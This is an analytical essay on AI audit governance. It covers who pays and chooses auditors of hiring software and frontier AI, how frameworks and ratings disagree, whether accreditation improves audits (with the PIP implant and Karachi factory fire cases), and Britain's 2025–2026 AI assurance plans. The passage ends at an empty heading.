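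Rating agencies paid by investors do not always do better than those paid by issuers. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that removing the incentive this creates would not by itself make ratings accurate, since poor methods can also cause errors.

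Defenders of hired auditors are right that paying for an assessment can make a company more open, and that honest assessors need skill as well as independence. But a company can be open with an auditor it didn't choose. Illinois, for example, gives the auditors of frontier developers a legal right to see unredacted documents. Such a right could give auditors the information without giving the company bargaining power over them.

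AI auditors may also have weaker reputations to protect than rating agencies. According to Penn State Smeal College of Business, three agencies do at least 95 per cent of the world's corporate bond rating business. A borrower that dislikes its rating has few other agencies to choose from, and each agency is well known and has a reputation to lose. A vendor of hiring software can choose a big accounting firm or one of several start-ups, some of them unknown to most of the vendor's customers.

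### HireVue and pymetrics

Two audits of hiring software, both from around 2021, show a kind of influence that the model leaves out. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its software. Critics had compared HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces and movements to pseudosciences that claim to read character from appearance. In early 2021 HireVue announced the results and, according to Tech Monitor, presented them as clearing its tools of bias.

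Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called the company's summary misleading because ORCAA had examined only a narrow use of the technology, assessments for early-career applicants. Raji and colleagues add that HireVue controlled the scope of the audit, communicated the results through its own public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

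Engler mainly criticized what HireVue said, and his criticism doesn't show that ORCAA reported anything false. ORCAA's reputation still suffered because of a summary it didn't write. Even when an auditor honestly answers the question it agreed to answer, the client can advertise the answer as if the question had been broader.

Pymetrics, which used computer games to assess job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to audit its software. The researchers published the results in 2021 in a paper they wrote with pymetrics employees. They concluded that the software checked its models against the four-fifths rule before use, as the company said it did. This audit was more open than HireVue's because anyone could read how the auditors had worked.

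Wilson's team called its approach a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues object that the approach let pymetrics help frame the questions and so compromised the auditors' independence. Wilson's team argued that companies are more willing to undergo audits they find practical and constructive. That is a reasonable argument for voluntary audits, since pymetrics could have refused to take part, but it is much weaker when the law requires an audit.

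The vendor in the earlier example could do the same by asking only whether qualified applicants have equal chances. Even the strictest auditor would then report that the tool passes, although it fails the four-fifths rule. The auditor would have no adverse finding to suppress, so p and q wouldn't matter. Having someone else choose the auditor would not help much if the vendor still set the scope and decided what to publish.

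### Dependence on access

Auditors who take no money from a company can still depend on it. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations that assess frontier AI generally get their funding from philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. They negotiate confidential contracts one at a time and need the developer's cooperation to examine its next model. They may therefore feel pressure to soften a conclusion or leave out an awkward detail.

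An auditor that takes no fee from a developer may still depend on it for access, which an assessor that specialises in frontier models may value more than a fee. Even a non-profit group with generous donors would therefore risk losing access if it published a damaging report. Pooled fees would not remove this pressure, but a legal right of access would remove much of it.

### Remedies and where people have tried them

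In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company: payment by insurers, payment by business customers in high-risk sectors, a common fund run by regulators, or a levy collected by an industry body. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve their systems without real scrutiny. They recommend more research rather than a particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The table also includes remedies under which the company still pays.

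| Remedy | How it could help | Where people have tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or public assignment | The company can't dismiss a strict auditor | Gujarat's pollution audits; US nursing homes, where the regulator chooses | The assigned auditor may lack the right skills |
| Pooled fees | The company can't withhold payment | Gujarat's experiment | Little use if the company still chooses |
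| Payment by insurers | The payer wants to know the true risk | Little evidence so far | Insurers care only about losses they cover |
| Payment by customers | The payer wants to know about faults | Brands that audit their suppliers | Customers may not share the concerns of the people affected |
| Rotation | Each client is worth less in future fees | US financial audits; California's greenhouse gas checks; Gujarat before 2015 | New auditors must learn the system again |
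| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't expect a job with the client soon | California's AB 1405, in one direction | Fees still create pressure |
| Bans on selling advice | The auditor has no other business to protect | US financial audits | Audit fees still create pressure |

Random assignment addresses the problem most directly and has the best evidence behind it. It would suit hiring software fairly well, because many auditors can calculate selection rates and check records. It would be harder to use for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier systems, many of them in government institutes, and most private groups specialise. Random assignment could therefore send experts on deception to examine defences against biological weapons. A public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified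 teams, though companies might then lobby it.

Vendors could easily afford to pool audit fees. If 40 vendors had a combined revenue of $1 billion and each needed a $100,000 audit, a levy of 0.4 per cent of revenue would cover the cost. But pooling does little on its own, since a vendor that still chose its auditor could pick the most lenient one and pay it from the pool. Gujarat's current system suggests a more promising arrangement, in which each plant pays for its own audit but can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

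A narrower reform came in 2008, when New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. Clients could no longer withhold the fee if a rating disappointed them, but they could still take their next bond to another agency.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of the paper's many authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers paid for audits. The argument is reasonable for cyberattacks and other losses that lead to insurance claims, but weak for unfair rejections, which rarely lead to claims.

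Customers have a more direct interest in the truth. If the hospital chose the auditor and the vendor paid a fixed fee, the auditor would have to satisfy the hospital to get more work from it. But the hospital's interests still differ from the applicants'. It might prefer not to learn about a bias it would then have to correct, or care more about filling vacancies quickly.

Rotation limits how much an auditor can expect from one client. If V in the original example fell from $400,000 to $100,000 because the auditor had to leave after another year, the cost of honesty would fall to $50,000, and the auditor would be better off being honest. But Gujarat's auditors already had to leave after three years, and they still falsified their readings, perhaps because a reputation for leniency helped them get hired by the next plant.

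Research on changing financial auditors is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits from changing the partner in charge, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that new partners find errors their predecessors missed. Changing the partner also leaves the firm with the same interest in keeping the client. For greenhouse gas emissions, California requires companies to change their verification firm every six years. AI auditors may need months to understand a company's data, and frequent changes could mean repeating that work each time.

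Bans on selling advice address the fourth row of the model's table, where $600,000 of possible consulting work outweighed the risk of exposure. The evidence supports them reasonably well. Emissions-testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed, and consultants recommended higher pay for chief executives at companies to which they also sold other services. However, one study of expert reports for takeover targets found no such effect on quality. A ban would be awkward for ethics auditors, who spend much of their time helping clients build basic documentation, as Schiff and colleagues found. The vendor would have to buy that help from a different firm.

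Cooling-off periods are easy to introduce, but they address a smaller part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues want them for people who move in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

All of this evidence comes from other industries, but a city or state could fairly easily test the most promising remedy, random assignment of auditors, on AI. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. It could let half the vendors keep choosing their auditors and randomly assign auditors to the rest, at a fixed fee and with a standard scope. A second team would recalculate a sample of results from both groups without warning. If auditors chosen by vendors understated the gaps between men and women more often than assigned auditors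 did, the city would have good reason to extend random assignment to every vendor.

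## Do different frameworks give different verdicts?

Random assignment would stop the hiring software's vendor from picking a lenient auditor, but the vendor could still pick a lenient framework. How much this matters depends on how often frameworks disagree. If they nearly always gave the same verdict, having several would mostly add cost. If they often disagree, a hospital that sees a system pass one audit and fail another needs to know why. One auditor may have made a mistake, in which case somebody should repeat the work. But if both measured correctly and applied different values, repeating the work won't help, and somebody has to decide which values should count.

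### How the same scores can pass and fail

Suppose a system scores 40 out of 100 on fairness, 90 on privacy and 80 on transparency. Two frameworks both require a weighted average of at least 70. Framework A weights fairness at 0.2 and the other two criteria at 0.4 each. Framework B weights fairness at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 each. The system passes under Framework A with an average of 76 but fails under Framework B with 58.

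- Framework A: 0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 76
- Framework B: 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 58

The system passes under A and fails under B, although the auditors agree on every score. With equal weights it would score exactly 70, so a slightly higher weight for fairness would turn a pass into a failure.

Verdicts can also differ because frameworks include different criteria or because auditors measure the same criterion differently. A framework that left out fairness and weighted the other two criteria equally would give the system 85. An auditor using framework B might use a different fairness test. The hiring tool, for example, failed the four-fifths rule but passed the equal-opportunity test. If a similar change of test raised this system's fairness score from 40 to 70, its total under B would rise from 58 to 76.

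Both frameworks also let a good privacy score offset a poor fairness score. Storing an applicant's data carefully doesn't help her if the software rejects her unfairly, so another framework might require a score of at least 50 on every criterion. The system would then fail however the criteria were weighted. This scoring rule reflects a moral judgement about which harms a vendor may offset.

### What AI frameworks cover

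Nobody seems to have published a study that applied several complete audit frameworks to the same AI system and compared the verdicts. The evidence is less direct, and much of it is about what the frameworks contain.

*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, broke 14 frameworks down into 595 questions and labelled each by topic. Five of the frameworks show how much the emphasis varies. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a question can have several labels.

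| Framework | Questions | Fairness | Privacy | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, from the EU's expert group | 135 | 19% | 7% | 10% |
| Guiding principles of the Dutch IT auditors' association | 124 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 72 | 1% | 1% | 47% |
| capAI, from the University of Oxford | 40 | 10% | 3% | 40% |
| GAFAI, from the German Informatics Society | 10 | None | None | 50% |

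The EU list has about 26 questions on fairness and NIST's framework has about one, so an auditor using the EU list would probably examine fairness much more closely. But the number of questions doesn't show how strict a framework is, since one demanding question can be harder to satisfy than 26 easy ones. The frameworks also date from 2018 to 2023 and have different purposes. The thesis is good evidence that frameworks differ in scope, but only suggestive evidence that their verdicts would differ.

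Sewandono also interviewed three AI auditors at a large accounting firm in the Netherlands. The auditors agreed on themes with the client, then chose questions from several frameworks to fit those themes. Two audits by the same firm could therefore use quite different criteria, which the client would have helped choose each time. A vendor that can influence the choice of questions might not need to look for a favorable framework.

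The thesis includes a trial on a system Amsterdam uses to monitor crowds. Sewandono asked 20 people at the site to rank seven topics, and derived a list of audit questions on privacy, transparency and fairness. He stopped there because the city wanted some control over which findings he published, so the trial produced no verdict to compare with another.

A better study would need more than one auditor for each framework. Suppose two teams using framework A and two using framework B examined the same 30 hiring tools. If the two A teams disagreed with each other about nine tools and with the B teams about ten, the framework would hardly matter, and the main problem would be inconsistent auditing. If the A teams agreed about every tool but disagreed with the B teams about ten, the frameworks would be the likely cause.

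### Official mappings

Several organisations have published mappings, or crosswalks, that match items in one framework with related items in another. A company can use them to avoid writing the same document twice. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a joint mapping of NIST's framework and AI Verify, and IMDA announced that the two "are aligned".

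The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that the items in AI Verify and NIST's framework don't match one to one. The mapping also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, the part that would measure how the hiring tool treats women, because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with.

Two mappings to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, show how much judgement it takes to match one framework to another. NIST's framework includes an item on evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. A mapping that Microsoft supplied and NIST published matches this item to two ISO clauses on assessing a system's effects on individuals, groups and society. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) instead matches AI Verify's fairness checks to ISO's controls on how a company develops,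 tests and operates its systems, and matches none of them to the clauses on assessing effects.

Both choices are defensible, since fairness matters at all these stages. But a company preparing for an ISO audit might bring an impact assessment as its evidence on fairness if it relied on the first mapping, or test records if it relied on the second, and an auditor could reasonably want both.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the page that lists these mappings, states that a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other. A revised mapping from NIST (2025) to ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's guidance on managing AI risks, identifies a clause on communication and consultation that has no counterpart in NIST's framework. An ethics auditor might look there for evidence that a company had listened to the people its system affects.

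Even if a mapping shows that two frameworks cover the same subjects, auditors using them may reach different verdicts, particularly when neither framework sets a pass mark.

### Ratings of AI companies

Ratings come closer to a real comparison, because different organisations have judged the same companies. Most of these ratings concern safety and security, although some also cover ethical matters such as privacy.

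Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, assessed 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the same headings for its "safety frameworks" domain, one of six. The table compares SaferAI's 2025 ratings with the scores in that domain and with the overall scores in the index's previous edition (2025).

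| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, overall, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.67 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 (C+) | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | 1.10 (D) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 (C) | C |
| xAI | 18% | 1.17 (D) | D |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that no company does very well. They disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI scored Meta two percentage points higher than Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind almost a full grade point higher than Meta in December 2025.

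Much of this disagreement may come from scope, since the overall score also covers matters such as current harms and protection for whistleblowers. In the last column, where the subject matter is closest to SaferAI's, Google DeepMind leads Meta by only one step. But that column is from a later year, and both companies had updated their plans by then. The table therefore can't show how much the two organisations would disagree if they assessed the same documents at the same time. The organisations also aren't entirely independent, since they divide the subject in the same way.

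Disagreement within the index is also difficult to trace. Seven experts graded the companies in 2026, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. An average of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F.

The ranking placed the Chinese developer Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, although Alibaba's letter grade was at least as high in every domain and higher in one. Rounding or the experts' different weights could explain this, but outsiders can't check. People who rely on an ethics audit face the same difficulty when the auditor publishes only an overall grade.

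### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors have faced a similar problem for much longer. Rating agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance, and these scores often conflict, agreeing much less closely than credit ratings do. MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ratings, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

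Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, used data from six ESG rating agencies to find out why their ratings differ. They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Two auditors judge fairness by different tests |
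| Scope | 38% | One auditor examines privacy and the other doesn't |
| Weight | 6% | Both examine the same things but rank their importance differently |

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", meaning that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. AI auditors may be at least as prone to this, because they often spend weeks with the company's staff. An auditor who has found a vendor organised and helpful might interpret ambiguous evidence on fairness generously. Having different teams assess different criteria would reduce the risk but cost more.

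The percentages probably don't carry over to AI. Ethics auditors often work with internal records, and many give a pass or a failure instead of a graded score, so a small difference in weights can decide the verdict when a system is close to the pass mark. The finding is still a useful warning to anyone drafting a common standard. Weights are easy to see and argue about, but if AI audits resemble sustainability ratings, agreeing on weights would remove very little of the disagreement.

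Two auditors may disagree about measurement because one has made a mistake, or because they hold different values and so choose different fairness tests. To find out which, a supervisor could give both auditors the same records and ask each to calculate the results of both tests. If they get different numbers for the same test, someone has made a mistake or the test is vaguely defined. If all their numbers match and they still disagree about whether the tool should pass, they disagree about values.

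Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising sustainability ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and nobody would have much reason to improve. They also find that the ratings are noisy but informative, especially about the relationship between sustainability and stock returns.

The argument against a fixed measure applies well to AI, where the methods are newer. Averaging several noisy assessments can also help. If four auditors each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the errors in their average have a standard deviation of 5. But averaging doesn't settle a moral disagreement. If one definition of fairness gives a score of 40 and another gives 70, the average of 55 doesn't correspond to a definition anyone holds. Sustainability researchers could also compare ratings with stock returns, but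 no similar outside measure exists for whether a hiring tool is fair.

### The arithmetic of framework shopping

Vendors can exploit disagreement between frameworks, whatever its cause. Suppose each of four frameworks passes an unfit system with probability 0.2 and a fit one with probability 0.9, and their results are independent given whether the system is fit. An unfit system passes at least one framework with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, and all four with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The table compares possible rules.

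| What the buyer requires | Chance that an unfit system passes | Chance that a fit system passes |
|---|---|---|
| A pass under one framework, chosen in advance by the buyer | 20% | 90% |
| A pass under any of the four | 59% | Over 99% |
| Passes under at least three | 2.7% | 95% |
| Passes under all four | 0.16% | 66% |

An unfit system is nearly three times as likely to get a certificate if its vendor can shop among frameworks. If 80 of 100 vendors have fit systems and 20 don't, about 5 per cent of the certified systems will be unfit when the buyer chooses one framework for everyone, compared with about 13 per cent when vendors can try frameworks until they pass.

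Requiring a system to pass all four audits excludes almost all unfit systems, but it also rejects a third of the fit ones. Requiring three out of four works much better here, because it still excludes nearly all the unfit systems and accepts slightly more fit ones than a single framework does. However, it means paying for four audits, and the buyer has to see at least three genuine results.

Real frameworks are unlikely to be independent, because they borrow criteria from one another and their auditors may read the same documents from the vendor. If the four always gave the same verdict, an unfit system would have a 20 per cent chance of passing under every rule in the table, and a fit one a 90 per cent chance. If they shared a verdict half the time and were independent otherwise, an unfit system would pass at least one framework about 40 per cent of the time and all four about 10 per cent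 of the time. Correlation therefore reduces what a vendor gains by shopping for a framework, but it also makes multiple certificates weaker evidence that a system is fit.

Frameworks with conflicting criteria could make shopping for a favourable audit even easier than frameworks with independent verdicts do. In the extreme case, where no unfit system could pass more than one of the four frameworks, 80 per cent of unfit systems would pass one.

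If the frameworks publish their criteria, a vendor may not need to attempt four audits. It can test its own product against each framework and pay only for the audit it expects to pass.

### Whether buyers punish leniency

Buyers can discourage sellers from shopping for lenient certifiers by ignoring those certifiers' certificates. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) modelled a seller who chooses a certifier, which studies the product and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. The seller faces a trade-off because a tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement is more persuasive.

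Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write the product's value to users as a + b + c. Everyone knows a. The certifier discovers b, the hidden quality. The seller chooses c, its concessions to users, such as cheaper licences. The certifier endorses the product if

a + b + c + απ ≥ 0

where π is the seller's profit and α is the importance the certifier gives to it. When α is zero, the certifier endorses only products that benefit users. As α increases, it tolerates larger losses to users.

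Suppose the seller makes no concessions and hidden quality is spread evenly between −$10,000 and $10,000. If a is −$4,000, the seller can choose a certifier that tolerates user losses of up to $6,000. That certifier endorses any product whose hidden quality is at least −$2,000, which is 60 per cent of them. The average hidden quality of endorsed products is $4,000, so users break even on average and are willing to adopt.

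If a is −$8,000, an endorsement from the same certifier no longer persuades users, because they would lose $2,000 on average. The seller needs a certifier that tolerates a loss of no more than $2,000, and such a certifier endorses only 20 per cent of products. So in the model, sellers of unattractive products choose stricter certifiers, the opposite of what critics of framework shopping fear.

Chiao and colleagues tested the predictions on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. Organisations friendlier to a technology's owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and more mature technologies tended to go to the friendlier organisations. Both results fit the model. But the concessions mostly concerned patents, so the study is only distantly related to ethics audits.

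Two of the model's assumptions also fit ethics audits badly. The model assumes that users know how strict each certifier is, but a hospital may never have heard of most of the frameworks its vendors use. It also assumes that users suffer from poor quality themselves, but unfair hiring software mainly harms applicants. A hospital that is indifferent to unfairness gives the vendor no reason to seek a strict certifier. Lerner and Tirole's finding that regulation sometimes can't improve on sellers' own choices therefore gives little support to letting vendors choose any ethics framework they like.

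### Hidden failures

Shopping for a certifier works best when failed attempts stay secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier and then, if rejected, to an easier one. Certifiers keep rejections secret partly because sellers want them to. Buyers then suspect that anyone with the easier certificate has failed to get the harder one. This stigma gives other sellers a reason to try the demanding certifier first, which confirms the buyers' suspicion.

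Farhi and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, compulsory disclosure of rejections, helps sellers and can leave buyers less informed. A seller that fears a public rejection may go straight to the easier certifier, so buyers never find out whether it would have passed the harder test.

This objection to disclosure is reasonable where audits are accurate, as they are in the model, where two audits of the same kind always give the same result. AI audits are probably closer to a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, which the paper also describes, in which raters make honest mistakes and sellers reveal only the ratings they like. The more mistakes the raters make, the more this selective disclosure matters. Since AI auditors still disagree about methods, the case for disclosing failed audits seems stronger than the case against it. Requiring every vendor to undergo the demanding audit would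 remove the incentive to avoid it, but would also remove free choice.

### Rival forest labels

Forest certification shows what can happen when frameworks compete for decades. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, which gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power. The American paper industry soon started the rival Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and in 1999 European forest owners founded another, now called PEFC, which endorses national schemes. A landowner who disliked the FSC's rules could seek a certificate from a scheme that landowners or their customers had set up.

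Standards rose in some ways during the rivalry. The American industry programme began without compulsory outside audits, but later adopted independent certification and moved to a separate governing board. Campaigners had pressed large retailers to prefer FSC wood, which gave the programme a commercial reason to become more credible. It is hard to say how much of the change came from competition and how much from the campaigns.

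AI ethics frameworks also compete with one another, but they do not yet face the same pressure from buyers. No ethics label for hiring software is well known enough for a campaign to ask hospitals to require it.

Some forests have both FSC and PEFC certificates, but this doesn't show that the two schemes usually agree. Owners who expect to fail the stricter audit have little reason to apply for it, so the forests with both certificates are the ones where agreement was most likely. Comparing AI frameworks by counting products with two certificates would have the same problem.

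## Does accreditation make audits better?

A careless auditor can misapply any framework, and most buyers can't tell. Advocates of a common standard therefore want an accreditation body to check auditors. This could improve audits by keeping out people who lack the skills, by making it harder for auditors to favour their clients, or by getting auditors to apply the same method consistently. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and little of it concerns accreditation itself.

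### Competence, impartiality and consistent method

Training seems to make auditors more competent. In the factory inspections that Short and colleagues studied, better-trained teams reported more violations. Raji and colleagues cite research in which food safety inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code to the same conditions. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

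It is less clear that formal entry requirements help. Several studies found that changes in licensing requirements for US accountants had no meaningful effect on the accountants' quality, and another found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' outcomes. This may be because entry requirements test what people know when they join a profession, while training and peer review change how they work.

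The evidence that accreditation makes auditors more impartial is weaker still. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in other industries and found accreditation in all six schemes where companies choose and pay their third-party auditors. Policymakers evidently hope accreditation will offset this conflict of interest, but its wide use doesn't show that it does, and the auditors who falsified pollution readings in Gujarat were certified.

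The best evidence on using a consistent method comes from Belgium, where financial audit standards became more specific. Joseph Carcello and two colleagues studied the effect on going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive. Raji and colleagues report that auditors made fewer errors and became more independent after the change, perhaps because an auditor with a clear rule can tell an unhappy client that the rule left no choice.

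The study is better evidence for clear standards than for accreditation, because Belgium already licensed its auditors before the change. A going-concern opinion is also easier to check than a verdict that a hiring tool is fair, because researchers can see which companies later failed. Other accounting research suggests that very detailed rules can make auditors complacent and less able to handle unusual cases.

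Raji and colleagues conclude that the literature strongly supports training, standardisation and accreditation for AI auditors, but the studies they cite make a much weaker case for accreditation than for the other two.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. EU law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV had to assess the system and the implants' design documents, then return periodically to check that PIP followed its procedures. The law allowed unannounced visits and product tests but did not routinely require them.

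TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence from TÜV on his orders. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

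A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013, but courts disagreed about whether TÜV was also at fault. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. German courts then rejected Schmitt's claim. But in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV had been negligent.

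TÜV was a large and experienced organisation, so a stricter test of its competence would probably not have exposed the fraud. TÜV needed to check more, and to do so without warning. EU law now requires unannounced visits to the makers of such devices at least once every five years. An AI vendor could similarly deceive its auditor by submitting one version of its hiring tool for testing and selling another.

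### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The standard covers health and safety, so the auditors were supposed to check whether workers could escape a fire. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Investigators found locked exits and barred windows.

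RINA was accredited to certify factories against SA8000, but it left the inspection to a Pakistani subcontractor. The inspectors either missed the hazards or visited after the factory had hidden them. Raji and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in factory monitoring by the accounting firm PwC. Its audits omitted several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance.

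In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire as part of an extortion scheme, but the arson does not explain why the doors were locked. Survivors and relatives sued the factory's main customer, the retailer KiK, in Germany. The German court dismissed the claim in 2019 because they had brought it too late, without ruling on whether KiK should have ensured better safety. Mediation in Italy over a complaint against RINA ended in 2020 without an agreement.

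The audits failed for different reasons. PIP's auditors were required to check too little, while the auditors in Karachi had an adequate standard but applied it badly. An accreditation body that only read RINA's procedures would have been unlikely to notice the second problem. Still, two disasters can't show how often accredited auditors fail, because factories are rarely investigated unless a disaster occurs.

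### What inspectors find in financial audits

An accreditation body usually examines an auditor's documents and watches some audits in progress. Auditors are likely to take more care while somebody is watching. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods. The PCAOB, the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies, reduces this problem by examining the files of finished audits.

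The board's inspectors still find many bad audits. In 2024, auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 39 per cent of the audits examined, down from 46 per cent in 2023 but up from 29 per cent in 2020. At the four largest firms, the rate was 20 per cent. All the inspected firms had registered with the board, so registration doesn't guarantee a sound audit.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, and an auditor with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. The trend doesn't show whether inspections work, since inspectors may have become stricter or picked harder cases.

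Raji and colleagues cite two studies that are more useful for that question. In one, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms that created the board. The firms that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from the firms that replaced them. But the reforms changed many rules at once, so inspections may not explain all of the improvement.

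The other study compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, mostly abroad, where some governments refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect did better work. Both groups had to register, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that inspection adds something beyond registration. The countries also differed in other ways, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

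### Britain's decision to build a profession first

The British government faced the question of accreditation in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September. It counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, a category that includes auditing, and found the quality of their services unclear. Some people in the field held certificates of competence, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, had issued them. The government weighed three options:

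| Option | What it vouches for | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Few suitable courses and qualifications exist |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms would work more consistently | It is slow and costly, and methods are still changing |
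| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Customers abroad would recognise it | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

The government judged the market too immature for the last two. Assurance firms often combine methods to suit each client, so certifying one method might reveal little about the whole job. Certification could also imply a consensus on good practice that does not exist, and make it harder for firms to change their methods. It also cited experience in cybersecurity, where certification under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms decided it was too expensive.

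The government was also cautious about its preferred option. It thought an official regulator for the profession might be premature, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from companies. A certificate or register would follow, perhaps for auditors first because auditing is relatively mature.

This order makes sense, but the objection to accrediting firms also applies to certifying people, since examiners have to agree on what a competent auditor does. The plan is also partly industrial policy. The government hopes the market will grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, so it may be reluctant to exclude many sellers.

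Progress has been slow. The group that is to do the work began only in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It will sit for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group, whose members include UKAS and BSI. Both have useful experience but would also gain from rules that required more accreditation or certification.

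techUK's *One year on* (2026), the industry association's notice for a meeting in September, reports that work on the code, the skills framework and the information map was under way. A new Centre for AI Measurement had opened at the National Physical Laboratory. But the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which the government had planned to open in the spring, was only then opening for applications.

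Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department behind the roadmap, while the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gained a seat in cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Narayan (2026) stressed testing by the state in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, writing that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies".

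Government funding follows the same pattern. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, about 11 times the size of the assurance fund. The institute tests advanced models for security risks, so the extra money will do little for job applicants whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) also points out that the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models.

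The consortium's announced tasks do not include inspecting the audits that firms have finished. A historical example in Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that this is a gap in the plans for a profession. Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

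### What auditors say about certification

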